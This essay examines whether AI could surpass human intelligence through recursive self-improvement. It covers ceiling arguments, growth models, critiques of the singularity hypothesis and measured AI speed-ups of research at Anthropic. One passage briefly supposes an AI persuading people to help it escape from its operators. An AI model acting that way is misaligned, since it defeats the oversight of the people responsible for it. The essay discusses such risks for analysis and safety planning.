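Many philosophers reject Searle's inference that a machine understands nothing if it only manipulates symbols. They reply that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either, yet a brain made of neurons does. But even if Searle is right, Stockfish can take its opponent's queen without wanting anything in his sense. Searle himself accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human. His argument, if sound, rules out a machine with a mind like ours, but not one that outperforms us or one whose training has led it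 to select harmful actions without anybody intending it.

### Ceilings above the human level

If machines can match people, they may be able to go further, but Ord lists six limits that a self-improving AI might reach.

Intelligence itself sets the highest limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game if it started at a disadvantage. A superintelligence left with only its king would lose at chess to any competent amateur with a king and queen. Some systems would also remain unpredictable because they are chaotic or contain other agents.

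Resources are another limit. A mind that used all of our galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars might be cleverer than one that used only the sun, but it would take a very long time to build. Two other limits depend on the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a chip than some other kind of program would. Training data may also run out, particularly for skills that people find hard to put into words. The first AI to improve itself may also have some flaw that stops it improving before it reaches any of the other limits.

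Ord doesn't say how high any of these limits are, and nothing in the list suggests that they are close to the human level. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. The limits on chips and neural networks may also be temporary, since researchers can switch to a different technology, though that could take decades.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, notes that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. He estimates that a simple arithmetic operation would therefore need about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and that the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules each. On these rough figures, physics allows a machine about a thousand times as energy-efficient as a brain, and unusual designs that don't erase information could do better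 still. A machine can also use more energy. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 100 million brains at Takahashi's figure. These figures don't show how much more intelligent the machine would be, since extra calculations may add very little to some kinds of thinking.

The speed of light limits how fast a large mind could react. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, close to the human brain's response time of about a tenth of a second. A mind as wide as the Earth's orbit would need about 17 minutes to send a signal from one side to the other. It could think very deeply, but it would have to leave urgent decisions to smaller parts of itself, which could react faster.

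### Data and cleverness

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that the lack of data and hardware would hold back a self-improving AI more than any lack of cleverness. He concentrates on prediction because nearly every other skill depends on it. His ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule,

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* once the predictor has seen the data *D*. P(*H*) is its prior, the probability it gave to the hypothesis beforehand.

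The predictor could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until the calculation is perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, but Benthall says it has no intelligent way of choosing one without data, so any improvement would be luck. Or it could get better data, which has no obvious limit but requires it to observe something. An AI that only rewrote its own code would therefore soon stop improving at prediction.

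A superintelligence that could see only the results of coin tosses would need as many tosses as a person would to tell whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51% of the time. The typical error in the estimated chance of heads after *n* tosses is about 0.5/√*n*. After 100 tosses it is 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 50% from 51%. Reducing it to half a point takes about 10,000 tosses.

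An AI might not have to rely on the results of coin flips, though. It could weigh the coin and measure its shape. Choosing a better experiment takes intelligence, and so does noticing something in old data that everyone else has missed. Einstein worked out special relativity largely from results that other physicists already had. Benthall also doesn't show how far away his limits are. An AI can't do better than a perfect calculation, but exact Bayesian reasoning about anything complicated is far beyond today's computers, so AI could improve enormously before reaching that limit. Benthall admits that his argument isn't decisive.

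The case for a limit is stronger where the data take time to appear. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Takahashi makes the same point about new computer hardware. Engineers have to test a new physical effect in the laboratory, at whatever speed it happens, and a simulation detailed enough to replace the test usually runs more slowly than the real thing.

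### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Picture a ball bouncing among fixed posts, with any error in its predicted position doubling at each bounce. If the error starts at *e* and the prediction becomes useless when it reaches *L*, the number of bounces that can be predicted is

log₂(*L* / *e*).

Suppose *L* is 10 millimetres.

| Error in the starting position | Improvement | Bounces predicted |
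|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mm | none | 10 |
| a tenth of an atom's width | a million times | 30 |
| about a hundredth of a proton's width | a million million times | 50 |

Each millionfold gain in precision lets us predict only about 20 more bounces, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Quantum mechanics makes the last row meaningless anyway. Takahashi finds the same pattern in computing. If each extra variable doubles the work needed to solve a problem, a computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. He concludes that an AI with somewhat more computing power than its rivals wouldn't automatically be able to outguess them, and might need a huge lead to do so.

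However, an agent may not need to predict a chaotic system that it can control. Someone who wants the ball in a certain corner can put up a rail, or pick the ball up and carry it there. If she can watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce, she has to predict only one bounce at a time, because each new measurement keeps earlier errors from growing. An autopilot similarly keeps a plane level through turbulence. An agent can also choose a plan that works wherever the ball goes.

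Controlling a chaotic system, though, requires access to it and enough force to make corrections in time. An AI that could watch the stock market but not trade could only try to predict it, while one that could trade would face other traders trying to predict what it would do. So how much chaos limits a superintelligence depends a good deal on what else it can do.

### Whether skilled people are already near the limit

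Even if the general limits are high, people may be close to the best possible performance at particular tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

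Their reason is that some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average. A good human forecaster who says 65% would average 0.2125, so a superintelligence could improve on that score by only about 1%.

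The argument depends mostly on the 70% figure. That may be the best anyone can do with polls and news reports, but a system that also understood thousands of local campaigns might justifiably reach 90%. Nobody knows how much of the error in human forecasts is unavoidable.

Forecasting tournaments give some evidence. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth against several hundred entrants, most of them human. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about trained people and especially teams of them. The Cup also rewards forecasters who update often, which is much easier for a program than for someone with a job. And it had only about 60 questions, while it would take about 1,300 to distinguish reliably between the perfect forecaster and the good one if every question were like the election above. A proper test would put an AI against a team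 of proven forecasters on a large set of questions, with the same information and deadlines.

The evidence on persuasion is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. That second difference is hard to describe as marginal, so expert humans were well below the limit in at least one kind of persuasion.

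Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on what counts as "against their own self-interest". A donor ends up with less money, but she may be glad to have given it to a cause she cares about. Persuading someone to give his savings to a swindler, or to help an AI escape from its operators, would be a much clearer case. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that the study didn't test this. But the result does count against their broader view that people are already close to the limit at persuasion.

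The most dramatic recent improvement is in mathematics, and it has no bearing on either prediction. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A mathematical problem with a definite answer has no unavoidable error, so Narayanan and Kapoor had no reason to expect AI to stall there. The score counts more against the view that machine learning can't cope with difficult, unfamiliar reasoning, although OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The score also doesn't measure how far AI can go beyond people, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

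Even if the quality of an AI's answers had a low ceiling, the AI could still produce them faster and in greater numbers than people can. Suppose no AI ever forecasts an election better than the best human team. An AI that matches that team in a minute can forecast the effects of 10,000 possible campaign decisions before the team finishes one, and its owner can then choose whichever looks best.

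## Whether self-improvement would carry AI far beyond human ability

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think AI could do much of the work of building a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. If this made progress faster and faster, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

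The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

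In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned this into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as the most intelligent person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
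3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the failure of bolder forecasts doesn't refute the argument. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, which he later marked as obsolete, predicted a singularity by 2021. Each premise also assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war, a ban, or a machine's lack of interest in building a successor could stop them.

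Premise 3 is that self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any they could, including itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

This shows that each machine could be better than the last, but not that the machines ever become much better than people. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the scores rise forever without passing 120. Chalmers therefore also needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 73rd generation is about a thousand times as intelligent as the original.

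His evidence for the thesis is that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example may show the value of a particular talent. Thorstad is right that the example can't support a claim about dozens of future generations.

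### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

Bostrom's 2014 book replaces the proportionality thesis with an equation:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires high optimisation power while recalcitrance stays low.

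In Bostrom's example, people supply a constant effort *c*, and the machine adds effort equal to its own intelligence *I*. He also supposes that recalcitrance falls as the machine improves, so that it equals 1/*I*. The equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

People working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. Once the machine contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Counting from that same point, its intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

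The predicted speed of growth depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. If recalcitrance stayed constant and all the effort came from the machine, its intelligence would grow only exponentially.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more thinking an AI could do if it used its thinking to get faster hardware or better algorithms, and whether it could keep using the gains to improve itself further. He calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

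Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The example shows that growth depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round produces, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

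He then describes what different returns would mean for AI. In a "fizzle", returns shrink so fast that reinvestment is pointless. If the gain from work is only the base-2 logarithm of the amount done, for example, a million units of work yield about 20 units, and adding those 20 to the original million yields only another 0.00003 units. In a "combustion", AI gradually joins an economy of billions of people and speeds up that economy's growth, perhaps until it doubles every few months. In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more hardware, and each improvement soon makes the next one possible.

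Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as much evolution as the step before it, so better minds don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence that intelligence doesn't become much harder to improve just below the human level, but evolution never selected for minds far above that level, and the steps it managed easily may be difficult to engineer.

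### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe the feedback with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*.

Here *A* is the AI's capability and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* (not Fermi's *k*) sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much a gain in capability speeds up the next gain. Doubling the capability doubles the speed of progress if *r* is 1, less than doubles it if *r* is lower, and more than doubles it if *r* is higher.

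Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.2 a year.

| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three curves look similar for the first two years. Capability then grows roughly as the square of time if *r* is 0.5, and exponentially if *r* is 1. If *r* is 2, it reaches a vertical asymptote, or singularity, passing every finite level before year 5. Any *r* above 1 eventually produces a singularity.

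Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. It would reach some ceiling first, and the equation would stop being accurate. Supporters of these models claim only that the equation could fit a large part of the rise.

The value of *r* depends on two opposing effects. A 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones describes technological progress as

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β),

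where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays the same, *r* is 1 − β, which is below 1. On this model, technology has grown exponentially only because the number of researchers has grown exponentially too.

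AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Let *C* be the amount of computing hardware and *A* the efficiency with which AI software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware do twice as much research, so *L* = *C* × *A*. If *C* stays fixed, putting this into Jones's equation gives

*r* = 1 + λ − β.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, AI labour raises *r* from 0.5 to 1.3. But if β is 1, AI labour raises *r* only from 0 to 0.8, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. An explosion therefore depends on whether λ is greater than β.

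For example, suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research than the one before, but also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a day. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the later ones together take three more years. But if each doubling takes two and a half times as much research as the one before, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows. An explosion can therefore continue while ideas get harder to find, as long as the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the difficulty.

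Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous or faster but no more intelligent. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since they could also try to make themselves more intelligent. Even without greater intelligence, they might be a speed or collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next one. In practice, AI improves in rounds. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time. It may be seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, months when a company trains a new model from scratch, and decades when engineers have to replace the machines that print chips.

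Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, as in the column where *r* is 2. Starting from 2, capability goes to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then about 10 trillion in the fifth year. It still never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

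- the generation times of all future rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all those rounds add up to infinity.

Self-improvement can reach an asymptote, where ability grows without limit in a finite time, only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years instead, the total is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough for an asymptote, because their sum is infinite.

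In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose researchers need 2 years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are AIs running on those computers, each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes 6 months, and so on, so computing speed becomes infinite at year 4. The last column below shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 3 months, perhaps because a factory can't make new chips any faster.

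| Speed compared with the start | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a 3-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 2 |
| 4 times | 3 | 3 |
| 8 times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 times | 3.875 | 4 |
| 64 times | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 128 times | 3.97 | 4.5 |
| 256 times | 3.98 | 4.75 |

With the minimum, the computers are 32 times as fast at year 4 and 256 times as fast at year 4.75. After that, their speed grows 16-fold every year but remains finite.

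Bostrom's example also changes a lot if the machine improves in rounds. If it improves once every three months, and the same equation sets the size of each improvement, it is about 6 times as intelligent at month 18 as at the start, and it passes 1,000 times its starting intelligence at month 30. In the original model, its intelligence becomes infinite at month 18.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. He expects that if there is an explosion, growth will accelerate while AI shortens generation times, continue at a steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally flatten near some ceiling. This doesn't reassure him, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

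His results also make an explosion hard to recognise, because without strong assumptions about the equation, no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out an asymptote. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, capability would look as if it were approaching an asymptote but would stay finite at every date.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

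Thorstad challenges what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that AI may come close to the human level, but he gives five reasons to doubt that this growth will happen.

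Thorstad begins by arguing that the hypothesis is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and that a few years of rapid growth aren't enough. In 1960, a team of scientists fitted a hyperbola to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the UN projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion in 2100. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the objection more broadly, arguing that every recursive process in Earth's history has met some limit, or the planet would not exist in its present form. This is a good reason to expect a limit, but a process can have enormous effects before it reaches one. The bacteria that first released oxygen by photosynthesis didn't multiply forever, yet they changed the whole atmosphere.

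The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because growing research effort offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

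The research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold over a period in which that number doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. A workforce of AIs that doubled in size or speed each time would easily keep up. It couldn't double through research alone, though, because somebody also has to build factories and make the chips.

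Bottlenecks could also limit how far self-improvement goes. If AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky notes that an AI can look for ways around its bottlenecks. That is a fair reply where a way around exists. A researcher who is short of chips can look for software that needs fewer, but she can't find out whether a new material lasts for a year without some kind of test.

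Thorstad's fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the energy they use threatens to overheat them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count strongly against endless growth in hardware but less against better software on existing chips, though software improvements must have some limit too.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

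Part of this depends on the choice of scale, as it does with Elo ratings. Another reply doesn't depend on any scale. A company that doubles its hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so total research effort can grow in proportion to hardware even if no copy becomes more intelligent. But Thorstad's objection still applies to the claim that this effort would produce minds of much higher quality.

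### The case for low recalcitrance

Thorstad also goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low. Three are that engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it runs faster, that an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress, and that its owners could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these improvements would help, but sees no reason to think they would help enough, or for long enough, to produce a superintelligence. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text, which made the models much more useful but didn't suddenly make them superintelligent.

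Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, or that one might begin once an AI is good enough at general reasoning to work on itself. Thorstad says these suggestions only restate the hypothesis. They describe ways an explosion could happen, but Bostrom would need evidence that either is likely.

Thorstad's most technical criticism is of the assumption that recalcitrance equals 1/*I*. Bostrom defends it by supposing that AI's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with past improvements in chips and software. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, since it had to rise 18-fold, and that doubling chip capacity doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

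The first half of this reply is weaker than the second. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, and Thorstad's 18-fold figure is the effort needed for one more doubling. The 21st doubling of chip capacity added about a million times as many transistors as the first for about 18 times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of more than 50,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. If intelligence rose by one unit with each doubling, recalcitrance rose 18-fold. Bostrom gives no reason to prefer the first scale, so his argument from the history of chips fails, but that history doesn't show recalcitrance is high either.

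### What the growth models add

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu study a feedback loop that spans the whole economy. If AI can do nearly all the work that people do, the economy can build workers as it now builds machines. Doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, and some of that output pays for more of both. This alone makes growth exponential, and any improvement in technology along the way makes it faster than exponential.

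In a simple model of this kind, growth can be explosive even if ideas are hard to find. Suppose multiplying all past research by 100 only doubles the level of technology. Technology then rises as roughly the 0.15th power of the number of AI workers, and *r* for the whole economy is about 1.15, still above 1. But this loop needs mines, power stations and factories, so each round could take a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth plausible but say high confidence in it is unwarranted, because regulation and physical bottlenecks could prevent it.

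In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) study the faster loop in which AI improves only software and the stock of chips stays the same. They ask how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once, which is the same condition as λ being greater than β. They think past data make this plausible, though the estimates are uncertain. Ord notes that they also consider AI that shortens its own training in every round, but don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

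These models show that diminishing returns need not stop an explosion. Thorstad asks for strong evidence that one will happen, and the models don't provide it, because a small change in λ or β can move *r* from one side of 1 to the other, and nobody can measure either very precisely.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could still change the abilities of AI systems within a short time, and by enough to matter for safety. This fits Ord's mathematics. A hundredfold improvement in three years would fall far short of a singularity, but it could leave people very little time to notice and correct a dangerous flaw.

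### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. A researcher with an idea for a better way to train models has to train one to find out whether the idea works. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula gives the rate of research as

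(½ *C*^ρ + ½ *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

with *C* for computing power and *L* for labour. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*.) The table shows the rate of research when *C* stays at 1 and only labour grows.

| Labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

The parameter σ measures how easily more thinking can substitute for more experiments. It is a good substitute when σ is 2, but when σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the rate of progress, and software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

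In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They reasoned that if computing power and researchers are good substitutes, a company will switch readily to whichever becomes cheaper relative to the other.

Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the first, which counted the total computing power available for research, computing power was a good substitute for labour. The second allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which means that a full-scale experiment needs more computing power. In that version, computing power and labour were complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The study has data on only four companies, too few to show which version is right.

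The choice between them depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a method that helps a small model usually helps a large one too, AI researchers could run thousands of small tests, and more efficient software would reduce the computing power each test needs. If many methods work only at full scale, or stop working there, the number of large training runs limits progress. Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, but if one in ten of today's experiments leads to an improvement, even perfect choices would produce at most ten times as many improvements from the same number of experiments.

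Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the time needed for physical tests would also limit how fast AI could improve. He accepts that this limit is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

A self-improving AI also needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that recursion alone doesn't provide one. A program that plays Go against itself can improve because the rules decide who won, and a program that writes proofs can use a proof checker. Improvement is harder when an AI must also improve the test it is judged by, because it could get better at passing a bad test. AI research has some good outside checks, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or whether its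 code runs, but there are few in the fields where Ord thinks performance may level off.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

These objections concern how fast AI could improve. None shows that it will stay near the human level, because slow growth can eventually go just as far. Thorstad calculates that something growing exponentially takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times as large at 2% a year, but only 20 years if it doubles every two years. Even with *r* at 0.5, where the percentage growth rate keeps falling, the example in the first table reaches a thousandfold increase after about 306 years, unless progress hits a ceiling or is deliberately stopped.

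How quickly superintelligence arrives matters more for what happens afterward. Thorstad points out that if it arrives slowly, rival projects would have time to catch up, which makes it harder to argue that a single project would leave them all behind.

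## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

Companies that build AI now use it for much of their own research, so if the feedback loop that Good described exists, it should show up in their results. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Depending on the measure, AI has made the company's work anywhere from slightly faster to twelve times faster.

### How much of the work AI does

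Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Each engineer was producing about eight times as much code, though Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a stricter measure, an index of how much AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If the ratings overstated Claude's role by about the same amount throughout, the 26% is too high but most of the rise is real.

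OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

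The share of work that AI does is not the same as the speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work instant but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 20 days, so it goes five times faster at most. If AI only makes those 80 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project goes

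1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A company could automate most of its research with modest results, then speed up enormously when it automated the last few per cent, because the work still done by people limits the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this limit. Claude produces so much code that human review has become the slowest step.

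Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code takes less time to write, researchers may also run experiments they would not otherwise have had time to code. These extra experiments would add to progress, though probably less than the ones researchers would have chosen first.

If 26% of Anthropic's research became instant and nothing else changed, its research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would also have to make people about 1.5 times as fast at the remaining 74%.

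### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model in October 2026 estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the estimate staff gave for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before.

METR called these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees answered without much thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

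In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered what a literal fourfold productivity gain would mean. AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work for every hour they work now, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, with no burnout or loss of quality. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

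Even a real twelvefold gain in labour would make progress less than twelve times faster if the supply of chips stayed the same. The speedup would be about 3.5 times in the middle case of the formula for combining labour and computing power (where σ is 1).

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for when it should have stronger security and monitoring in place: when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it had not reached this threshold. It had become less confident of this, however, because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement in its latest models (Benzinga, 2026).

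Anthropic was even less sure in the version it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up could plausibly have passed 2.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

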